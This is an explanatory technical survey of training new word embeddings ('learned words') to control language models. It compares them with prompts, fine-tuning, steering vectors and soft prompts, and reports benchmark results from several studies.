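If a new word has an output vector, its training can include exercises other than requests. Africa and Holmes wanted to use new words as labels for bad behaviour in a later round of training, a technique called inoculation. They thought a label would work better if the model could also answer questions about it. For each behaviour, they prepared about a thousand pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request, with the behaviour in one answer and not the other. They then turned the pairs into six types of training exercise.

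| Form | Exercise | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Name the distinctive behaviour in this text | The new word, or an ordinary word if the behaviour is absent |
| Recognition | Does this text contain [new word]? | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Which of two texts contains more [new word]? | A or B |
| Counterfactual | Which of three changes would remove [new word] from this text? | The right option |
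| Description | Say in one sentence what the behaviour in this text is | A sentence containing the new word, if the behaviour is present |
| Request | Give me a [new word] answer | An answer with the behaviour |

Only the last form comes from Hewitt and colleagues. Africa and Holmes used the plain likelihood loss because most of the forms already contrast the two kinds of answer within the question, and because the correct response is often a single word or letter.

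This recipe was chosen after a pilot of 96 training runs, which covered three concepts and two small Qwen models with four and nine billion parameters. Each word had to pass two tests on pairs of answers the model had not seen in training. The recognition test measured how reliably the model gave a stronger "yes" to an answer with the behaviour than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the pass mark was 0.80. The consistency test showed the model two answers in both orders and measured how often it picked the same answer both times, with a pass mark of 0.60. A model that always chose the first answer would score zero.

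Words trained on a mixture of naming, recognition, comparison and counterfactual questions passed the tests for both models and all three concepts, although one of 18 repeat runs fell just short on consistency. When Africa and Holmes trained on the same pairs written only as requests, the words failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss. APO-up did better than the likelihood loss on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. Removing the penalty on vector length hardly affected these tests, changing the recognition score by less than 0.05.

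### Controlling and naming

Training on requests teaches the model to use a new word only for producing answers. In a request, the word comes before the answer, and any vector that makes the right tokens follow will do. To recognise an example, the model has to relate the word to an existing text and answer "yes" or "no". Training on requests doesn't require the vector to support this.

People expect an ordinary word to help them both produce examples of a concept and recognise them. Someone who understands "flattering" can write a flattering letter and can also point out the flattery in someone else's. A learned word that only controls a model's behaviour would be of little help to a researcher who wanted to ask the model whether a text is an instance of one of the model's own concepts.

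However, the pilot probably exaggerates the difference, because both tests resemble the recognition and comparison questions in the successful recipe. The model had already seen that format when it learned the words that passed, but not when it learned the words trained on requests. Africa and Holmes also scored the words only as names, so a word that failed could still have changed the model's answers very effectively, as the words that Hewitt and colleagues trained purely on requests did with Gemma.

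## How well do learned words control a model, and do they combine?

Hewitt and colleagues tested their Gemma words on 100 new questions from the LIMA dataset. To compare concepts as different as length and flattery, they needed a common scale. For each concept they took the average score of Gemma's default answers (*b*), of the training answers (*t*), and of the answers Gemma gave when the request contained the learned word (*x*). The gap closed is

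(*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*).

Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default and 1.9 with the single-sentence word. The training answers for that word averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed 41.0 of the 41.7-sentence gap between the default and training averages, or 98%. A word that changed nothing would score 0%. A score above 100% means that the word moved Gemma's answers past the training average, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

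### Seven simple concepts

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than Gemma, rated the answers from 1 to 10 for flattery, refusal and wrongness, and software counted the rest. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which Gemma had ten examples in its prompt instead of a trained word.

| Concept | Measure | Default | Training answers | With learned word | Gap closed by word | Gap closed by ten examples |
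|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% | not tested |
| Short answers | Words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% | not tested |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 71% |
| Use of "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% | 13% |
| Flattery | Rating | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 30% |
| Refusal | Rating | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 67% |
| Wrong answers | Rating | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 49% |

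The learned words closed 92% of the gap on average. The word for long answers was the exception, closing only 4% when trained with the simpler likelihood loss. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain the failure. Long answers may be harder because Gemma has to keep producing new content long after it would normally stop to reach 1,500 words, whereas it can shorten an answer just by stopping early.

### Five concepts from AxBench

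Hewitt and colleagues do not report how well Gemma would have followed the original English instructions, but they do make this kind of comparison for five concepts drawn at random from AxBench, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. Gemini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for fluency and for following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), and is zero if any rating is zero.

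| Concept | Learned word | Description in the prompt | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and places | 1.89 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| Forms of "write" | 1.78 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
| Payments and salaries | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| Streams and streaming | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.01 |
| Images and their data types | 1.82 | 1.81 | 0.00 |

The learned words did about as well as the descriptions on four of the five concepts. With the word for payments, Gemma got full marks for including the concept but followed the user's instruction less well. The words could not do much better than the descriptions, because Gemma wrote the training answers from those same descriptions. These results show that one vector can replace a short English phrase with little loss.

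### When is training worth it?

For the test with ten examples, Hewitt and colleagues told Gemma that it was about to learn a new word, "~foo", and showed it ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. They did not train an embedding for "~foo". Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, whereas Hewitt and colleagues report 101% for learned words on the same five concepts. Both averages leave out the two length concepts, including the one on which learned words did worst.

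Stronger models learned far more from the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%. Part of Flash's lead comes from its score of 140% on using "like", which it did even more than the training answers. If scores were capped at 100%, Flash would average 85% and Pro 83%. Both scored only about 40% on giving wrong answers, perhaps because they had been trained so heavily to give correct ones.

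So a capable model can pick up most of these concepts from ten examples in its prompt, without the 2,100 examples or the access to its parameters that training requires. Companies generally withhold that access for their strongest models. A learned word makes most sense for a small open model that people will use for the same purpose many times, because the word takes up one token in each request, while the ten examples have to be included and processed every time.

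A long explanation in the prompt can also make a model less likely to follow its other instructions. *Concept Tokens* (2026) reports training the embedding of a single new token on a collection of definitions of a concept. One concept was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence with the errors corrected. Putting all the definitions in the prompt produced recasting more strongly than the token did, but the model often failed to follow other instructions, such as asking the learner a follow-up question. It followed them more reliably with the token.

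### Learned words and fine-tuning

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared their two Mistral words, "~short" and "~kidmode", with LoRA, which changes the model itself. They fine-tuned the same model on the same answers, leaving the new words out of the requests, and tested both methods on 300 questions.

Mistral's default answers averaged 303 words and the training answers 41. With the learned word, the average was 53, which closed 95.5% of the gap. The fine-tuned model averaged 346 words, which widened the gap by 16.5%. It sometimes repeated the same sentences until it reached the output limit, and this raised the average. Its median answer had 75.5 words, which would close 86.9% of the gap. For child-friendly answers, which GPT-4o-mini rated, the learned word closed 69.2% of the gap and fine-tuning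 60.3%.

Park and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for both methods. Settings that suit the 4,096 numbers in a learned word may not suit the more than three million in LoRA, and the repetition suggests that they didn't. They acknowledge that they did not search for a good fine-tuning setup, so their experiment cannot show that a learned word would beat LoRA with well-chosen settings.

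They also tried the written instructions used to generate the training answers. These closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers, almost the same as the learned word, and 85.7% for child-friendly answers, clearly more than the learned word. When someone could already describe what they wanted, written instructions worked at least about as well as training a word. The learned word's advantage over fine-tuning is mainly convenience, since a user can leave the word out, whereas only whoever runs the model can switch off a LoRA adapter.

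### Rephrasing, negating and joining

People can use an ordinary word in new sentences. Hewitt and colleagues tested how well this holds for five of their words: the ones for single sentences, "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. Words trained in only one sentence closed 101% of the gap in that sentence and 75% in rephrased requests. Training with varied phrasings raised the figure for rephrased requests to 96%, or 105% with the added penalty on vector length.

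For requests such as "Give me a not ~flattery answer", the score was 100 minus the gap closed. Words trained on one sentence scored 76%, and words trained with varied phrasings and the penalty scored 91%. Both scores overstate how well negation worked, because a model that ignored the negated word would give its default answer and score 100%. A score of 76% means that asking for no flattery, for instance, still tended to produce some.

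Requests with two learned words were harder. The words trained on one sentence scored 52%, close to the roughly 50% a model would get by fully obeying one word and ignoring the other, if both count equally. Varied phrasings raised the score to 76%, but adding the penalty on vector length lowered it to 54%. Some pairs are also difficult for any model to satisfy. For example, an answer that refuses a question can hardly be factually wrong about it.

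Park and colleagues found a similar weakness in Mistral. When a request contained both of their separately trained words, the answers stayed fairly short, with 84.5% of that gap closed, but the score for child-friendliness dropped from 69.2% to 23.4%. Some of this loss may come from a conflict between the two concepts, since very short answers leave less room to explain things simply.

### A trained word for "and"

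Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, treated combining behaviours as something that needs its own token. They began with 15 behaviours that software can check, including answering in Spanish, writing in capitals and using 10 to 50 words. To train a token for one behaviour, they ran the same frozen model twice on each question, once with a written instruction and once with the token in its place. The token started as the average embedding of the words in the instruction, and training adjusted it until the model gave nearly the same probabilities in both runs. The token is therefore a compressed instruction by design.

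They then froze these tokens and trained one more to go between two of them and mean "and". It began as a vector of zeros, and an extra term in the loss kept it from pointing in the same direction as any behaviour token. They trained it on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) had their own tokens but were left out of this training.

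The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, satisfied every request in a combination that included at least one of those four behaviours. Each figure is an average over all possible orders of the requests.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Tokens side by side | 62.1 | 33.2 |
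| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by the trained "and" | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 |

The trained "and" worked with behaviours it had never joined before, and with three at once although it had only learned from pairs. The ordinary "and" worked noticeably worse between these tokens. This counts somewhat against the idea that a learned word simply becomes part of the English a model already knows, since the best results required replacing a very common English word with another learned one.

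The tokens' lead over written instructions also depends on the model. With Llama, OLMo and Gemma models of four to eight billion parameters, the tokens did about as well as instructions or slightly worse. On Gemma3-4B they scored 37.4% for two behaviours, against 39.9% for instructions. Using both beat instructions alone on all seven models in the main comparison. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth behaviour on a larger Qwen model, the tokens fell behind, scoring 53.5% against 64.4% for instructions, and their accuracy varied by 60 percentage points depending on their order.

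### Words for skills

A word could also help a model do something it otherwise does poorly. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, first looked for ordinary words that already do this. They gave four open models three examples of XOR, an operation that returns 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they match. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy more than adding a description of the rule. The name "XNOR", for the opposite operation, didn't help. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in recent books, so the models' training data probably included many more worked examples that use it, which may explain the difference.

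Berthon and colleagues then tried to create such names by training. They taught a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, and then froze the model. They trained one new word for moving the last digit to the front, so that 472 becomes 247, and another for replacing odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, so that 472 becomes 101. Each "word" was a sequence of 20 trained vectors, so it was closer to a soft prompt used in place of a word than to a single new token.

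The researchers trained each word on 100,000 examples, some with the new operation alone and some that combined it with one or two known operations. In each run, they kept one known operation out of these examples and later tested the new word in combination with it. Average accuracy was 72% for the digit-moving word and 85% for the odd-and-even word. Training on combinations seems to be what lets a word combine with other operations, since accuracy dropped to 46% and 36% when the examples contained only the new operation. After training on the new operation alone, the odd-and-even word worked 99% of the time with an operation that leaves the digits unchanged, but never with adding 1.

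LoRA reached nearly perfect accuracy on the combinations of operations seen in training, and so did 20 trained vectors placed at the start of the prompt instead of inside it. Both were less reliable with the missing operation, and LoRA did worst. In one test, the new words also became less accurate with the missing operation when each had more than 20 vectors, probably because they could then fit the training combinations too closely.

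In a test with ordinary language, Berthon and colleagues trained words on Llama-3.2-3B for two forms of argument, modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") and the statistical syllogism, which applies a rule that is true of most cases to a single case. Each word had 300 training examples, none of which required both forms. When the prompt contained both words, along with a definition and an example of each form, the model usually used both arguments in one short text. The test covered only one pair of forms and 50 requests, and GPT-5 both wrote the training answers and graded the results.

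### A concept with no ready name

Researchers have mostly trained vectors for concepts that people can already name, such as flattery, German and modus ponens, which are easier to test. Success with these concepts shows that a vector can replace an instruction, but leaves open whether a vector could capture a concept that nobody could have written an instruction for.

The closest thing to an exception in these experiments is a word that Hewitt and colleagues called "likely". It stands for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The difference must average at least 0.03 in log-probability per byte of text, which makes each byte about 3% more probable. English has no everyday word for this concept, but people chose it and can define it in a sentence.

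They trained it together with a word for shorter answers and one for answers with more numbers. If a training answer fit more than one description, they also used it for requests that combined the words. They compared the learned words with prompts containing five examples of the requested combination. For a single concept, the score is the share of answers that have the requested property. For combinations, it is the harmonic mean of the shares for each property, so a score of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of answers had all three properties.

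| Request | Five examples | Learned words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Examples in the prompt worked better than the learned words for short answers and about as well for numerical ones. The learned words worked much better for "likely", which is hard to pick up from five examples. When the request used all three words, 67% of answers were likely, compared with 24% when the prompt used examples, but only 47% were numerical, compared with 87% with examples.

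However, "likely" may have partly meant "short". In the training data, short answers were often likely too, and 63% of the answers to requests for a likely answer were short. The word for short answers produced likely answers slightly more often than "likely" did, at 72% against 67%. Hewitt and colleagues reply that only 4% of answers were short when the request was for a numerical and likely answer, so the model was not simply cutting its answers down. But only 24% of the answers to that combined request were likely. The word "numerical" alone had produced likely answers 10% of the time, so "likely" did add something besides brevity, though much less than one would expect from its score of 0.67.

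## How does a learned word differ from a steering vector?

Researchers can also control a frozen model with a steering vector, which they add to its internal activity while it runs. The simplest kind is a list of a few thousand numbers, the same size as a learned word's embedding. The two differ mainly in where they enter the model, which explains many of their practical strengths and weaknesses.

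### The two interventions in the same notation

Write *h*(*i*, *l*) for the model's activity at position *i* in the text after layer *l*. At layer 0, this is the embedding of the token at that position. A learned word with the trained vector *e*, placed at position *j*, sets

*h*(*j*, 0) = *e*.

Steering takes a vector *v* and a chosen strength α, and changes the activity after some middle layer *m*:

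*h*(*i*, *m*) → *h*(*i*, *m*) + α*v*,

usually at every position *i*.

A learned word influences later positions through attention, the step in each layer that combines information from the tokens so far. At each position, attention gives every available token a positive weight and takes a weighted average of the information from all of them. Suppose that this average would be *o* without the learned word, that the other tokens' weights add up to *A*, and that the learned word contributes information *c* with weight *a*. The new average is

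(1 − *w*)*o* + *wc*, where *w* = *a* / (*A* + *a*).

The weight *a* depends partly on the activity at the position where the model computes the average. If *A* is 9 and *a* is 1, the learned word supplies a tenth of the average. At another position *a* might be 9, and the word would supply half. A steering vector has no such weight, so every position receives the same α*v*. (A real layer computes several of these averages in parallel, each in its own "attention head".)

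Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how unevenly an ordinary prompt influences a model. They ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt, and calculated the difference in its internal activity at each token. If the instruction worked like a constant steering vector, this difference would be the same at every token. When they told Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and they saw the same pattern with other instructions and models. They did not test learned words, but a learned word works through the same attention step, so its influence is probably uneven too.

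Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved that steering a single existing token can have the same effect on one attention head as adding a token to the prompt, under fairly mild conditions. The steered token must receive the combined attention weight of the two tokens and supply the weighted average of their information. But the weights vary between positions, so a shift that is exact at one position may only be approximate at another. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the errors generally grew as the prompt got longer. The proof also assumes that the rest of the model's activity stays fixed, so it does not show that the two methods are equivalent over a whole answer.

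### Where steering vectors come from

The simplest method is to take a difference of averages. Researchers collect texts with and without a concept, run the model on both, and subtract the average activity for one group from the average for the other:

*v* = average activity with the concept − average activity without it.

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) does this with many matched pairs of examples. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also describes variants that use the direction in which the activity varies most, or the direction a classifier learns for telling the two groups apart.

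A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activity vector into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the vector from that list. Researchers train it to reconstruct the vector accurately while keeping the number of active features low. Each feature has its own direction *d*, which can serve as a steering vector. Researchers can add a multiple of *d* to the activity or fix the feature's value at α. If the feature's value was *z*, fixing it at α is the same as adding (α − *z*)*d*, so less is added when the feature is already strong.

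The third method is to train the vector directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2022 in which researchers started with random vectors and trained them until GPT-2 reproduced chosen sentences. This training can use the same likelihood loss used for learned words, with the vector in a middle layer instead of at the input.

For machine concepts, the sparse autoencoder has an advantage over the other two methods because it finds features without anyone choosing a concept first, although someone then has to work out what each feature represents. Difference of averages and direct training both need examples of a concept that someone has already picked out.

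### Grammar and negation

A learned word has a place in the text, so the words before it can change its effect. In "Give me a not ~short answer", the activity at "~short" can already reflect the "not" by the middle layers. A user can also ask for a ~short summary followed by a full explanation, and the sentence makes clear that only the summary should be short.

Unlike a word, a steering vector has no position in a sentence. Adding two steering vectors to the same layer is the same as adding their sum, which doesn't depend on their order. The sum cannot specify which behaviour should come first or which part of the answer each one applies to. An engineer could change the vector halfway through an answer, but would have to decide when.

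The closest thing to negation with a steering vector is a negative strength, which pushes the model towards the opposite of a concept instead of its absence. If *v* is the difference between short and long answers, subtracting it pushes the model towards long ones, whereas an ordinary request for an answer that isn't short would allow one of normal length. A single vector also can't handle an instruction that takes a value. Heyman and Vandeputte give the example of "include two sections" and "include three sections", which are the same type of instruction but need different numbers.

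A model can apply its knowledge of grammar to a learned word, but it won't necessarily do so correctly. Earlier experiments showed that learned words can lose much of their effect when a request combines them.

### Strength, side effects and access

A steering vector has an adjustable strength, which is useful when someone wants a little more or less of a behaviour. However, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, describe the need to choose a strength separately for each vector as one of the method's two main limitations. A learned word has no strength setting, so users have to rely on adverbs such as "slightly" or "extremely", which the model may not interpret as intended.

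Steering vectors can also damage the text. A steering vector usually acts on every token, including those unrelated to the concept, and a strong enough push can make the answer incoherent or irrelevant. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe steering with sparse autoencoder features as "controlled damage". A badly trained embedding for a learned word can also produce odd text, but the attention step determines how much each token draws on the new vector.

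The model's original behaviour returns when steering is off, just as it does when a learned word isn't used. But a user invokes a learned word by typing it, while whoever runs the model switches steering on. Steering then applies to the whole answer unless they limit it.

The methods also require different access. Training a learned word takes gradients, but afterwards the word is one more column in the embedding matrix and the model runs as usual. A steering vector computed as a difference of averages needs no gradients, but somebody has to change the model's activity while it generates text. A person with only a chat window can do neither, though typing can produce some steering effects. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) reproduced a steering vector for answering in German almost perfectly with ordinary tokens in the prompt.

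A steering vector for one layer has no more trained values than a learned word, but some newer steering methods train many more. One version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method trains two vectors and a constant for every layer, or 52 vectors across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods on a common set of concepts. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, which have two billion and nine billion parameters. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features.

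Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from the model under test. To test steering, the researchers drew ten new instructions per concept and generated answers at 14 different strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and evaluated it on the other five, using the harmonic mean of the concept, fluency and instruction-following scores described earlier. For the prompting baseline, they put a prompt about the concept, written by a language model, before the instruction.

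They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score in the table is roughly the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Both columns are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
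| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Directly trained vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. It came fairly close to prompting on the smaller model, but only prompting improved greatly on the larger one. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers follow the user's instruction less well.

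The difference of averages was the best detector in the table but steered poorly. A direction can therefore reliably indicate that a concept is present without giving much control over it. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score to 0.917, but their steering score fell to 0.157.

The low score for sparse autoencoders may be due as much to the labels as to the features. If the automatic system mislabeled a feature, steering with it would fail the test even if it changed the text consistently. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

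### Better steering since AxBench

Researchers have since raised the scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that few features both respond to a concept in the input and affect the output. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score of sparse autoencoders on the larger Gemma model.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and matched features to users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites, though still below prompting. Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But steering closed most of its gap with prompting in how well the answers included the concept, which supports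 the suspicion that bad labels had hidden what some features could do.

The very low score for directly trained vectors also seems to reflect how Wu and colleagues set up the method. Their vectors scored 0.001 on the later layer of the smaller model, while very similar vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained for the same layer scored 0.504.

Heyman and Vandeputte's best method imitates the uneven influence of a prompt. It computes a steering strength at each token from the activity there, and it is trained to reproduce the activity that a written instruction would have caused. When they applied it at every layer, it scored 0.871 on the smaller model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 1.075 for prompting. It scored higher because the answers included the concept more fully, but on the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to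 the user's request. On a separate test of formatting instructions with the larger model, prompting was still clearly better, with 85.7% accuracy compared with 71.9% for the best steering method. Combining the two reached 93.1%.

Other researchers have steered fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues trained the vector's strength along with its direction and applied it to only a few tokens in the prompt, which worked better on AxBench than steering the whole text. Zhu and Zhu used existing steering vectors but steered only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They tested this on four models and five tasks, including refusing harmful requests, being polite and formatting answers to maths problems. It often kept much of the control and did less harm to the model's accuracy on other questions. It could affect the format of a final answer even after a long stretch of reasoning.

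In these respects, steering has become more like prompting. A vector that changes one prompt token and then influences the answer through attention is fairly similar to a learned word, although it still enters at a middle layer and has no grammatical role in the sentence.

### Direct comparisons with trained tokens

Radevski and colleagues included steering vectors in their study of combined behaviours. On Qwen3-8B, when a pair included a behaviour left out of the training of "and", vectors made with CAA satisfied both requests in only 0.5% of answers, compared with 44.8% for a combination of separately trained LoRA adapters and 76.9% for the trained tokens. A language model also rated the quality of answers that met the requests. Those from steering vectors averaged 1.1 out of 5, and those from the tokens averaged 4.9.

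One standard steering method failed badly on this task, but that isn't enough to conclude that the input is always the better place for a vector. Radevski and colleagues trained their tokens to match the effects of written instructions, whereas the CAA vectors were differences between averages. The task also suited steering poorly. Adding a constant vector may make answers shorter, but there is no obvious way for it to keep them between 70 and 90 words. A fairer test would train two vectors on the same examples with the same loss, one at the input and the other in a middle layer.

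Hewitt and colleagues tested learned words on five AxBench concepts but did not include steering vectors, so their test does not show how the two compare. Their scores also can't be compared directly with Wu and colleagues' published ranking, because prompting averaged 1.82 in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment but 0.894 in the ranking. The learned words averaged 1.79, and most of the difference between that score and the 0.894 must come from the set-up.

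Their model was newer, and they tested only five concepts instead of 500 for each layer. They had 670 training examples per concept, over four times as many as AxBench provides, and took them only from general text, whereas AxBench also includes code and mathematics. They also used a different model to judge the answers. Any of these changes could raise the scores, so the results only support comparing the learned words with the prompts in the same experiment.

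### Putting internal activity in a word's place

An activity vector from a middle layer has as many numbers as a word embedding, so researchers can put it where a word would go. Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, use this to get a model to describe its own activity. Researchers record the activity while the model processes one text, then insert it at a placeholder in a second prompt, where they ask what the placeholder means. The model continues as if the placeholder were an ordinary part of the prompt.

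A model may not interpret such an input well without further training, because its early layers normally process word embeddings, not activity from later layers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) therefore trains a copy of the model to answer questions about inserted activity, taken from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers. The training used a LoRA adapter and about a million examples, and took 10 hours on one high-end chip for Qwen3-8B. After training on activity from the original model, the copy could also answer questions about fine-tuned versions of that model.

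According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), these oracles make things up, give vague answers, and offer no reliable way to check whether an answer reflects the activity. An oracle may also reconstruct the text around the recorded token and answer from that, in which case it would score well without finding any further information in the activity. The standard method inserts the activity after the second layer, so the activity doesn't enter the model the way a word normally does. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

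An inserted activity vector also differs from a learned word. It usually comes from one token in one text, so it may mix a general concept with details of that passage. Asking a model about the vector tests whether the model can describe it, but a word should also work in requests, after "not", and alongside other words. An oracle is a model with extra training to answer such questions, but a learned word has to work in the original model.

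Apparently, no one has yet turned an unnamed feature into a word that people can use in sentences. The five AxBench concepts come closest, since every AxBench concept began as a label for a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2. But Hewitt and colleagues used the English labels to produce their training answers and trained the words in Gemma 3, without using the original features. The words' meanings therefore came from the labels, whether or not the labels described the features accurately.

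A more direct attempt would start with a feature that has no good label. Researchers could steer a model with it, collect the answers, and train a new word on the contrast between those answers and the model's default ones. They would need a feature that changes the text without damaging it, or the word might reproduce the damage. They could then check whether the word activates the original feature and works in sentences unlike those it was trained on.

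## Can people read the meaning of a trained input vector?

The embedding of a learned word has the same form as the embeddings of ordinary words. If a vector trained to make a model give short answers ended up next to "brief" and "concise", people could work out its meaning from its neighbours. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on soft prompts, which also consist of trained vectors at a model's input.

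### Where trained vectors end up

Soft prompts began as a way to adapt a model by training far fewer numbers than fine-tuning does. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant trained them for a model called T5 in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). A soft prompt of five vectors for the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters, contains only 20,480 trained numbers. Longer soft prompts matched fine-tuning of that whole model on a set of eight language tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results.

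The training loss depends only on the model's answers, so nothing keeps the vectors close to real words. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, point out that a vocabulary fills very little of a high-dimensional space, so a trained vector will probably be far from every word. The model processed only the embeddings of real tokens during its original training, so its response to a point between two words may be nothing like a blend of its responses to those words.

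### Listing the nearest words

The simplest way to read a trained vector is to list the vocabulary items closest to it. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths.

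In the earlier toy model, one training step moved a new word for short answers from (1, 1) to (1.37, 0.27). Suppose that (1, 1) was the embedding of "general", and that the vocabulary also contains "island" at (2, 1) and "brief" at (2, −2). The cosine between the new word and "island" is

(1.37 × 2 + 0.27 × 1) / (1.40 × 2.24) = 0.96.

The same calculation gives 0.83 for "general" and 0.56 for "brief". The nearest word is therefore "island", which doesn't help explain what the new word means. In this model, "island" makes short and long answers equally likely, while the new word gives the short answer a probability of 0.70.

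Lester and colleagues found that the tokens nearest to a vector in a real soft prompt at least made sense as a group. One vector's five nearest tokens were all forms of "technology", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors did not form such clear groups. A soft prompt trained on yes-or-no questions often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" nearby, and about a fifth of those questions were about nature or science. But the nearest tokens for a whole soft prompt, read in order, did not form an understandable instruction.

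The nearest tokens don't work as an instruction for the model either. According to Patel and colleagues, replacing a soft prompt with its nearest tokens removes all of the improvement from the soft prompt.

### Prompt Waywardness

A list of neighbours can also be perfectly readable and wrong. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to do one task while their nearest words spelled out an unrelated text. They added a second term to the usual loss:

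*L* = task loss + 0.01 × (average squared distance to the text's embeddings).

The distance is between each trained vector and the embedding of the word at the same position in the chosen text. Training started from those embeddings, and the second term kept the vectors close to them. The researchers then read each vector as the word that had the highest dot product with it.

They used GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and 62 texts. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large collection of text. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length without the second term. The last column of the table shows how closely the nearest words matched the unrelated text, where 100% is a perfect match.

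| Task | Accuracy without the second term | Accuracy with it | Match with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective text | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

A 94% match usually meant that one word differed. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though its nearest words were exactly those of an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, though its nearest words were a line of computer code.

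Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that correctly described the task. The soft prompts tied to these texts lost about as much accuracy as the ones tied to irrelevant texts, roughly 1.5% of the original accuracy in both cases. If closeness to the right words helped, they should have lost less.

In the toy vocabulary, both (4, 0) and (10, 7) have "island" as their nearest word by cosine. The toy model gives the short answer a probability of 0.98 for the first vector and 0.02 for the second, so two vectors with the same reading have opposite effects. In a real model, each word is likewise the nearest neighbour of infinitely many vectors in the region around it, and the layers above can respond very differently to different vectors in that region. Khashabi and colleagues prove that many vectors share the same nearest word under any standard measure of distance, so switching to another one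 would not fix the problem.

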